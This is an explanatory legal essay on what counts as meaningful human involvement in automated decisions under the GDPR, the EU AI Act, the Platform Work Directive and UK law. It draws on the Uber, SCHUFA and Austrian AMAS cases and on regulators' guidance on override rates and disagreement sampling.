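Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines that Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, summarises: the intervention must be more than symbolic, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice from the Dutch data protection authority to the finance ministry, adds a knowledge requirement. The official handling a case must know how the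 automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. (The authority has also drafted separate guidance on meaningful human intervention.)

These criteria are hard to check. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. Much therefore depends on which side has to produce the evidence.

### Uber's risk team

The best-known case concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. They asked Uber to explain the automated decision-making behind the deactivations. Uber replied that people had made the decisions.

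According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the Uber ruling, Uber's risk team used software to detect potentially fraudulent behaviour, and Uber closed an account only after two employees agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human intervention. In the same month it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) say the Ola judgment was the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

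On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber's reviewers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber maintained that at least one member of its Kraków risk team had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

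The appeal court found that Uber had not proved that the Kraków team's work made a difference. It did not find that the team didn't exist or that its members never opened a file. Uber's description of its procedure had been enough in 2021, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of how it worked in practice. Records of cases in which the reviewers had cleared a driver would probably have helped Uber more than a second signature based on the same fraud signal.

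Contact with the driver matters for a similar reason. A driver accused of taking a fraudulent detour might be able to show that the road was closed, information the software may not have. Without information beyond the system's signal, even a conscientious reviewer has little basis for rejecting that signal.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, but that this was insufficiently shown for the fourth. The closing paragraph of WageIndicator's summary states that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. This contradicts the summary's own account of the court's reasoning and *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) by Eurofound, an EU agency, which reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence on the facts.

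The reviewers' role mattered so much because the court applied Article 15(1)(h), the right to information about the logic of automated decisions, only to decisions covered by Article 22. Where the right applies, Metikoš explains, the company must disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Trade secrets do not justify withholding everything.

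Metikoš criticises the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had already granted a similar request even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that convinces the court that a human reviewed the decision has to tell the driver less about the software that may have influenced the reviewer.

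A second Uber appeal judgment, issued the same day as the one on deactivation, dealt with matching drivers to passengers, pricing and average ratings, and a third concerned Ola. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads the rulings as treating the effects as significant because the decisions influenced how much work and income drivers received, or involved accusations that could lead to them losing their taxi licence. The court also took into account that such decisions were repeated.

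The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### Fines for decisions without a human

The Dutch authority later imposed a far larger sanction on Uber, fining it €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about the process. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

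CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that cooperated in the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention", so the decision did not depend on the quality of the Kraków team's work. The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority's deputy chair responded that suspended drivers had no income "from one moment to the next".

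Uber could have people carefully review permanent account closures and still breach Article 22 if software had suspended the driver before anyone reviewed the case. A two-week suspension may hurt a driver who pays rent from weekly earnings as much as a fine would. The appeal will test whether a brief suspension is significant enough to fall under Article 22, and whether the authority has the facts right about permanent closures.

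*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had earlier fined two food delivery companies: Deliveroo's Italian company (€2.5 million in 2021) and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary (€2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024). Among other breaches, it found that Foodinho had not secured riders' right to obtain human intervention and contest automated decisions. These findings concern the second of the two human roles, the person a rider can turn to after the software has decided.

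Authorities can use a system's design and records to show that no human reviews its decisions. Showing that an existing reviewer contributes nothing is harder because it requires evidence about that person's work. The largest fine so far therefore gives companies less guidance on inadequate review than the 2023 appeal judgment does, even though the judgment was only about access to information.

### SCHUFA and the score that became the decision

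In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) looked at the influence of the automated output rather than at how a particular employee had reviewed it.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After receiving a negative report, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

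The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, sets out how the Court reached that result:

1. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced that result by profiling, so it rested solely on automated processing.
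3. The score significantly affected the applicant because it largely determined what the lender did.

The third step relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was inadequate. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. A score that lenders treated as one minor factor among many might not count.

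The Court also reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, the duty to explain the score would fall on the bank alone, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant could then be left without an explanation from either company.

The Court relied on how regularly a low score led to a refusal, so it did not need to decide whether bank employees were tired, badly trained or overly trusting. The employees may have had full formal power to grant the loan. Low scores can regularly lead to refusals because of automation bias, because a bank's policy forbids lending below a threshold, or because the scores are accurate. The judgment does not define "strongly". Its finding about refusals concerned low scores, so it does not show that a good score effectively guaranteed a loan.

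Çapkurt considers the case unusually easy to decide because the banks' practice was known. If an organisation does not reveal how its staff respond to scores, the person affected and the judge will struggle to find out.

The judgment alarmed the Dutch government, whose tax authority uses profiling to select returns for manual checks. The state's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, advised in March 2024 that selecting someone for an extra check was probably itself an automated decision with significant effects. The data protection authority disagreed that October, saying an agency may select cases automatically without a specific law if, among other conditions, consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. It said an ordinary extra check would not normally affect someone significantly, but automatically storing or sharing the resulting risk label could.

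The disagreement is about where the decision occurs. A taxpayer whom software selects every year may spend days producing documents even if a fair-minded inspector always clears the return. Çapkurt finds parts of the authority's advice hard to reconcile with Article 22(1) and argues that the advice overlooks requirements under European human rights law.

Courts and authorities have continued to apply Article 22 to scoring. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit indicators, a German order of November 2025 requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin judgment of August 2026. The Berlin judgment upheld an authority's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

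### The Austrian job-seeker system

Austria's public employment service is a closer test of how an organisation can keep advisers independent of a score. From 2016 it developed AMAS, a statistical system that estimates a job seeker's chances on the labour market. The estimate was meant to support advisers, who also talk to each client about their wishes, career so far and reasons for being unemployed. The service planned to require advisers to use AMAS from January 2021, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) records.

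Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set aside a lower court's ruling in favour of the employment service. The lower court had relied on the advisers' final say and on instructions and training meant to stop them from adopting the calculated result unthinkingly. After SCHUFA, it was no longer enough that advisers formally had the final say, and the lower court had to examine whether the result would in practice determine how they classified people. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) discusses the two cases together.

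Instructions and training are relevant to that question but not enough to settle it, because advisers also need time to follow them and the freedom to change a result.

A later Austrian ruling accepted the system. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes several safeguards:

- The algorithm could not overwrite an adviser's change.
- Offices tracked how often advisers changed results, so they could intervene if someone routinely accepted them.
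- Advisers had to explain their assessment to the job seeker and document any disagreement.
- An ombudsman in each office handled complaints.

These safeguards are more concrete than what Uber showed the Amsterdam judges. The mandatory consultation gives the adviser information that the statistics lack, and documenting disagreements creates evidence a court can later examine. Tracking changes is a limited safeguard, because the override rate alone does not show whether an adviser is deferring to the system or checking it carefully.

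The dispute began before the system became compulsory, so the courts had little evidence from compulsory use. They could assess whether the safeguards were well designed, but not how advisers would behave after three years of seeing mostly plausible scores.

### The Platform Work Directive

EU lawmakers have since written specific rules for the kind of work at issue in the Uber cases. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through digital platforms, whether or not they are legally employees, and its Article 10 deals with human oversight.

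Platforms must have enough staff to oversee decisions that automated systems take or support. These staff need the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override automated decisions. The Directive protects them against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate the effects of such decisions at least every two years. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent a recurrence, such as changing the system or no longer using it.

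Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that is equally harmful. This would have ruled out automated suspensions like those in the Dutch fine case, whether or not a few days without income are "significant". Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and to a review of such decisions, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

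The words "take or support" make much of the argument about "solely" unnecessary. A platform cannot escape the oversight duties by showing that an employee approved the software's recommendation. Article 10(5) could still produce nominal reviewers, because a person who approves fifty suspensions an hour has formally taken fifty decisions. The requirements on staffing, competence and authority give courts grounds to object to such review. The protection from dismissal also addresses overseers' fear of being punished for disagreeing, a fear that neither Article 22 nor Article 14 mentions.

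Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. If a state is late, drivers there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private platform, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. These drivers still depend mainly on the GDPR and any national rules already in place.

### Complying with Article 14 while breaching Article 22

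Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a firm could comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR if strong reliance on advice turns it into an automated decision. They point out that the CJEU considered the whole lending process, while the AI Act addresses the choices of providers and deployers. An overseer who is fully aware of automation bias can still defer to the score.

The two provisions ask different questions:

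| | Article 14 AI Act | Article 22 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Significant decisions about people based on their personal data |
| Who must comply | The provider | The controller, which is usually the organisation using the system |
| Question about the human | Can people oversee the system effectively? | Did the automated output in practice settle the decision? |
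| If there is no real human role | The system fails the requirement | The decision is lawful only under an exception |

A hypothetical lender builds its own scoring system, which makes it both provider and deployer. In one month its loan officers receive 200 low scores. They have training on automation bias, can see the evidence behind each score and are free to overrule it. They overrule the four scores that are wrong and correctly refuse the other 196 applicants. Their detection rate is 100%, so their oversight is as effective as it can be. Yet 98% of the low scores led to refusal, which sounds very much like "almost all".

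However, the officers may have reached the same 196 refusals from the evidence, in which case it would be misleading to say that the lender drew strongly on the score. Asking whether the score influenced the officers fits the purpose of Article 22 better than simply counting agreements, which would penalise accurate systems. But the 98% agreement rate would not show that the officers decided independently, so the lender would need other evidence, such as decisions by officers who assessed a sample of applications without seeing the score.

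The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS were more hopeful in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the opinion suggested qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. That is plausible if Article 14 requires effective oversight, because overseers who have their own evidence, enough time and real authority are less likely to let a score alone determine the decision. If a warning notice were enough to comply with Article 14, compliance would be very weak evidence that Article 22 was also respected.

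A firm can therefore comply with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions but breach Article 14 of the AI Act, or the reverse. Heavy reliance on a system's output does not by itself prove a breach of the GDPR, because the decision must also have significant effects and fall outside the exceptions. A lender could accept that its refusals are automated and rely on the customer's explicit consent, provided it offers proper human review afterwards. That consent does not release the provider of a high-risk system from Article 14.

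In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the text would make clear that a firm may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. If lawmakers adopt it, some firms will have less reason to employ nominal reviewers, because they could defend the decision as openly automated.

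## Dutch guidance on counting and sampling disagreements

As long as Article 22 keeps its present form, organisations that want a decision to fall outside it need to know what kind of human review is enough. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on this, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and a final version in July. The draft consists largely of questions for the people who design a review process, such as whether overseers have more information than the algorithm and how many cases they handle each day. The authority warns against treating the questions as a checklist, since not all of them fit every process.

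### From the draft to the final version

The final version keeps the draft's four parts: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises the responses to the draft. Several respondents wanted the guidance to address AI literacy, and the final version expects overseers to have it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Respondents also asked what counts as a "decision" and when a decision "significantly affects" someone. The final version answers neither question. The authority acknowledged this in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and promised further work on such concepts.

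Others wanted to know the document's legal status. Digital Policy Alert describes the guidance as a set of requirements, but the authority presents it as practical help. The binding rule is Article 22, so an organisation does not break the law merely by leaving one of the document's questions unanswered. The authority can still interpret Article 22 in line with its guidance, as it did soon afterwards.

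On 8 August 2025, about two weeks after publishing the final version, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote to the Dutch Tax Administration, asking it to examine the software that selects tax returns for manual checks. An annex to the letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), sets out what the regulator expects of human review. Employees must understand the software, as the regulator's 2024 advice already required, and have all the information relevant to the decision, including anything the taxpayer can add. They must also be able to go against the software, and do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders them, the decision may still count as solely automated.

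The Tax Administration had more than 100 such tools in use, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. The authority told the Tax Administration to assess whether the human involvement was meaningful, and to submit a plan for the whole review by 1 December 2025.

### What the four parts cover

The part on people starts with details that a person can notice but an algorithm may miss. A misplaced comma can make an amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore asks whether overseers can correct data, add information or contact the person concerned. It doesn't want unlimited inquiries, because requests for more information can be a burden and human judgement can introduce prejudice. Where nobody can master both the subject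 and the software, it suggests a "team in the loop" that combines both kinds of expertise.

Under technology and design, the authority considers how the screen affects judgement. A risk score of 0.5 means little to an overseer who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. People also tend to be swayed by the first thing they see, so a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of a file can affect how they read the rest. The authority wants training to cover both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

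The part on process deals with timing, workload, authority and support. A person who only checks a finished output usually has less influence than one who draws a conclusion from several pieces of information. The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it is wary of daily targets. It also considers whether reviewers can use their formal power to override in practice. In one example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system.

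Governance covers written policy, training and monitoring, and is meant to keep responsibility with the organisation. Respondents to the consultation had warned that organisations might blame individual overseers for errors caused by much broader choices. They also wanted training for managers, not only for the people who review cases.

### Measures against routine acceptance

Several of the draft's proposals address overseers who have stopped thinking about each case. One is to present scores neutrally, because a red risk score can lead an overseer to suspect fraud before opening the file. The authority also suggests sometimes replacing a general score with a specific concern, such as theft, burglary or vandalism, which gives the overseer something to check. Varying the format may keep overseers alert, but the authority acknowledges that this can also change their decisions. Two people in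 the same situation could then receive different outcomes because their files looked different.

Overseers could also regularly decide some cases without the algorithm. This keeps their own skills in use and lets the organisation estimate how much the system influences their decisions. Suppose overseers reach the same result as the system in 90% of the cases they decide alone, but accept its output in 99% of similar cases when they can see it. The output then seems to change about nine decisions in every hundred. These changes may be improvements, because a good system should sometimes change an overseer's mind.

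Another proposal is to mix in people whom the algorithm did not flag. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) had explained this idea using a fictitious travel insurer whose algorithm selects claims for a fraud inspector. The insurer also sends the inspector a random 10% of claims, regardless of how the algorithm would have assessed them. If the inspector cannot tell which claims were chosen at random, they cannot assume that the algorithm flagged a claim just because they received it.

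The random claims can also reveal types of fraud that the algorithm overlooks, which makes them one of the few remedies for errors of omission. They help detect discrimination too. Suppose 95% of the claims the algorithm selects come from people of one nationality, but that nationality accounts for only 15% of the fraud in the random sample. The algorithm then appears to focus far too much on that group.

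Random checks put a burden on people whom nobody suspects, so the authority wants organisations to weigh the interests involved. A random sample would hardly justify searching someone's home. Where a flag leads directly to exclusion, the organisation has to sample from the flagged cases instead. For example, a shop whose software blocks online orders would let a few flagged orders through at random to see what happens.

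The authority also recommends explaining on the screen how the algorithm arrived at a score. This conflicts with hiding which claims were chosen at random, because an inspector who sees a score and an explanation for only some claims knows that the algorithm selected those. The insurer could reconcile the two recommendations by revealing the score only after the inspector has recorded a first judgement.

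The authority also suggests monitoring overseers by planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", and by the much simpler method of counting how often they reject an output.

### What an override rate can show

According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version still includes override rates among its monitoring measures. In the draft, the authority described the count of overrides as a possible starting point for further investigation. It cannot be much more than that, as the following example shows. Two overseers each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

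| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Right outputs rejected | 10 | 25 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 70 |

The last row assumes that rejecting a wrong output leads to a right decision, and that rejecting a right output leads to a wrong one. Without review, there would be 50 wrong decisions. The two overseers override the system at the same rate, but the first reduces the number of wrong decisions to 40, while the second raises it to 70, which is worse than having no review.

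The rate does put a ceiling on how good an overseer can be. Someone who rejects 30 outputs cannot have caught more than 30 of the 50 errors, so the detection rate is at most 60%. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong:

detection rate ≤ override rate / *e*

If a system gets 50 outputs in 1,000 wrong, an overseer who rejects only five of the 1,000 can have caught at most 10% of the errors. An organisation with a good estimate of the system's error rate would then know that most errors got through, without re-examining any cases. A very low override rate can therefore reveal poor oversight, though no override rate can prove that oversight is good.

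Setting a minimum rate would be a mistake for the same reason. An overseer told to reject 3% of outputs could pick 30 at random and would catch, on average, one or two of the 50 errors.

### The EDPS and the presumption of automation

The EDPS covered many of the same topics two months after the final Dutch guidance, in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers human involvement "meaningful" if a person's assessment, rather than the computer, determines the consequences, while the EDPS considers it meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions.

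The second overseer in the example changed 30 outcomes after a genuine assessment of each case, so they could pass the Dutch test, but they would fail the EDPS's test because the decisions got worse. The Dutch definition fits the wording of Article 22, which turns on whether a decision was solely automated, not whether it was right. The EDPS's definition is closer to the reason for having an overseer.

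The EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation", under which the deployer should treat a system as if it operated autonomously, and apply effective human oversight, where people rely heavily on its recommendations. One of the paper's examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

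The Dutch questions follow the usual approach, in which an organisation starts with a human reviewer and looks for weaknesses in the arrangement. Under the EDPS's presumption, it would start by assuming that the reviewer adds nothing, and would have to build in something that makes a difference, such as an interface that prompts critical thought. If review is not meaningful under the Dutch guidance, the organisation may need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) to take the decision at all, whereas the EDPS's presumption has no such legal effect.

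It is hard to decide when the presumption applies, because a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove heavy reliance. Applying the presumption too widely does little harm if the only result is extra care, but would be much harsher if a court used it to restrict decisions. In either case, an organisation that wants to show that its overseers contribute something needs evidence about the outputs they accepted.

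### How disagreement sampling works

The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse cases in which overseers override the system, and to use patterns of disagreement to inform monitoring, training and updates. This is a good way to find faults that overseers already notice. But when overseers rely too heavily on the system, their decisions are recorded as agreement, so re-examining only the disagreements will miss over-reliance.

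Disagreement sampling means choosing cases for independent re-examination according to whether the overseer, the system or a second reviewer disagree. To measure over-reliance, the organisation has to include some cases in which they agreed. For the first overseer in the example, it could proceed as follows:

1. The organisation divides the 1,000 cases into 30 rejections and 970 acceptances.
2. An independent examiner goes through all 30 rejections and finds that 20 of the outputs were wrong and 10 were right.
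3. The organisation draws 100 of the 970 acceptances at random, and the examiner decides them without seeing the output or what the overseer did.
4. The examiner finds about three errors, because the 30 missed errors make up 3.1% of the acceptances.
5. The organisation scales this up. Three errors in 100 cases suggest about 29 in 970.
6. The estimated detection rate is 20 / (20 + 29), or about 41%, close to the true figure of 40%.

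An organisation that stopped after the second step would know that two-thirds of the rejections were justified but would not know about the 30 missed errors. It might even reward deference, because an overseer who rejected only the two most obvious of the 50 errors would have a perfect record among the disagreements while missing the other 48.

The estimate is rough, though. With three errors in the sample, a 95% confidence interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 6 to 83, so the detection rate could be between 19% and 77%. The examiner would find no errors in about one sample in 25. The second overseer missed 45 errors, so a sample of the same size would contain four or five, which is too close to three to tell the two overseers apart. The rejections distinguish the overseers much better in this example, since 20 of the first overseer's 30 were justified and only five of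 the second's.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that a random sample can serve as a reference only if it contains enough cases. Re-examining 400 acceptances instead of 100 would narrow the range for the detection rate to roughly 30–55%, but would take four times as much work. An office could also combine samples from several months. If it wants to assess its oversight as a whole rather than each person's performance, it can combine the samples of all its overseers.

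This sample comes after the overseer's decision, whereas the travel insurer adds its random claims beforehand. An office that shows its overseers only flagged cases needs both kinds of sample, or it will not detect errors of omission.

### A second reviewer or a second model

A blind second review takes at least as long as deciding the case from scratch. At 20 minutes per case, the 130 re-examinations in the example would take about 43 hours. The review has to be blind because a second reviewer who sees the output may defer to it as the first one did, and one who sees a colleague's approval may be reluctant to contradict it.

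Even then, as with the AI Act's two-person rule, the second check adds little if both people are prone to the same error, for example because a document is missing or an office policy is mistaken. Respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation raised "selective automation bias", in which an overseer follows the algorithm for one group of people but uses their own judgement for another. If the overseer accepts harsh outputs about a group out of prejudice, a second reviewer with the same prejudice may well reach the same harsh result unaided, so the sample will not reveal the problem.

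Second reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of cases would disagree with about eight of the 100 sampled acceptances, although only three of the outputs were wrong. If the office counted all eight as missed errors, it would badly underestimate the overseer's performance. A third person or a panel therefore has to settle the disagreements, which adds to the cost.

A second model is much cheaper to run and can check all 970 acceptances. Suppose it disagrees with 60 of them, and 18 of those accepted outputs are wrong. An examiner who reads the 60 cases would find all 18 errors, compared with about three in a random sample of 100. Reading the disagreements is clearly the better use of an examiner's time for finding and correcting individual mistakes.

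Reviewing disagreements is less suitable for measuring the number of mistakes. The other 12 errors are among the 910 cases in which both models and the overseer agree, and these may be the hardest to detect. Two models that learned from the same past decisions are likely to repeat the same mistakes, so a newer version of the original system would be a particularly poor choice of second model. The office still needs to check a random sample of the 910 and weight the results. If it re-examines 100 of them and finds one error, that error represents about nine, which brings the estimated total to 27.

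An examiner who knows that a case is on the list because the second model objected can also defer to that objection, just as a reviewer can defer to the original suggestion on the screen. Mixing the 60 cases with random ones, without marking which is which, would reduce this risk, as it does for the travel insurer's inspector.

### Why Polish advisers rarely changed a profile

Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to profile unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could change what the system recorded, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, citing research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022), reports that they rarely went against the algorithm's result. It gives no figure for how often they did.

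It attributes this to fear of punishment. According to the advisers' handbook, the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. One adviser from the pilot study recalled that the trainer, who had helped to design the tool, warned staff not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

Some of these advisers may not have had automation bias. An adviser who sees that a profile is wrong and leaves it alone produces the same record as one who never noticed, so neither the override rate nor a sample of accepted profiles can be used to tell them apart. An office would have to ask its advisers, preferably letting them answer anonymously. Training on automation bias might help those who missed the error, but those who saw it need protection from the ministry.

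Recording changes is not in itself the problem. The Austrian employment service also tracked them, so that its offices could intervene when an adviser routinely accepted the results. In Poland, advisers expected to have to justify changing a profile, while accepting it carried no comparable risk.

Disagreement sampling can create the same pressure. If an office re-examines every rejection but only about a tenth of acceptances, as in the example above, overseers will soon learn that accepting attracts less attention. The office could also require written reasons for a random share of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always less work. It could use the results to fix the system and the procedure before judging any individual overseer.

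The Dutch authority recognises that monitoring can make overseers less willing to question an algorithm, and thinks organisations can help prevent this through how they conduct and explain the monitoring. It wants training to make clear that rejecting an output has no negative consequences. But its draft is ambiguous about mistakes. It advises against punishing overseers for making one, but adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for them. An adviser who has heard the Polish trainer's warning would probably remember the possible consequences rather than the advice against punishment.

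Respondents to the consultation suggested letting overseers record that they disagree with the algorithm, so that others can later reconstruct how a decision was made. These records could capture doubts that never lead to a change, and would give an office a third group of cases to sample, those in which the overseer accepted the output with reservations. Whether overseers record their doubts will depend on who reads the entries. Polish advisers who expected the ministry to question them would have had little reason to put their doubts in writing.

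## Human involvement in hiring decisions under UK and Californian rules

EU authorities inferred from the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR that human involvement must be meaningful. The UK has written this requirement explicitly into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

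### The UK test

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". As before, the rules apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and rejecting a job application usually has such effects.

The test for meaningful human involvement has changed less than the consequences of failing it. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new articles generally allow them, but Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them give their views, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful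 human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles in March 2026. The Information Commission has since replaced it, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) notes, but still publishes under the old initials. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls review before a decision takes effect "human involvement" and review that someone requests afterwards "human intervention". As under the EU rules, only human involvement can keep a decision from counting as solely automated.

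### What the recruitment review found

*Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published alongside the draft guidance, uses evidence that more than 30 employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The ICO stresses that its work was not an audit or an investigation. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may be more confident in their practices than those that decline, so solely automated decisions could be more common among employers that did not take part.

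The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers mostly used the tools early in the process, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate roles where CVs reveal little. Some tools scored CVs and written answers, others assessed candidates through games or psychometric tests, and some analysed speech in video interviews to predict personality. Employers also filtered out people who answered "no" to questions such as whether they had the right to work in the UK. The ICO doesn't count those filters as decisions, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

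Most employers described their scoring tools as decision support. They told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually selected candidates for the next stage. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

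*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's review, gives the example of a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

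The manager in this example has the same training and authority for every candidate, but is meaningfully involved in only some of the decisions. The ICO therefore looks at each decision about each candidate, whereas the Court of Justice in SCHUFA looked at how lenders generally responded to low scores. Under the ICO's approach, an employer cannot defend its treatment of other candidates by showing that it considered the shortlisted ones carefully.

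Managers in this position also spend their time where mistakes are easiest to find anyway. An interview will probably reveal that the tool wrongly marked a weak candidate green, but nobody is likely to find out that it wrongly marked a strong candidate red, because the employer never meets that person.

The ICO examined organisational processes rather than outcomes, and its review does not report how many employers had managers who neglected low scorers. The review does cite a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

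Employers' labels for their tools are a poor guide to how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes this partly to organisations calling their systems "decision support", and infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment review casts doubt on that inference, because employers in it used the same label for tools that the ICO thought were making the decisions. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but an employer whose managers read only the applications rated green could honestly give either answer.

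Because these employers didn't believe they were making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place. Their privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or referred candidates to another company's policy, so a rejected candidate would have had little reason to suspect that nobody had read the application.

### What the draft guidance asks of a reviewer

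The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the relevant chapter of the draft guidance, sets out five things that a human should do or have:

- Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
- Be able to influence the outcome.
- Have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- Have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
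- Take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

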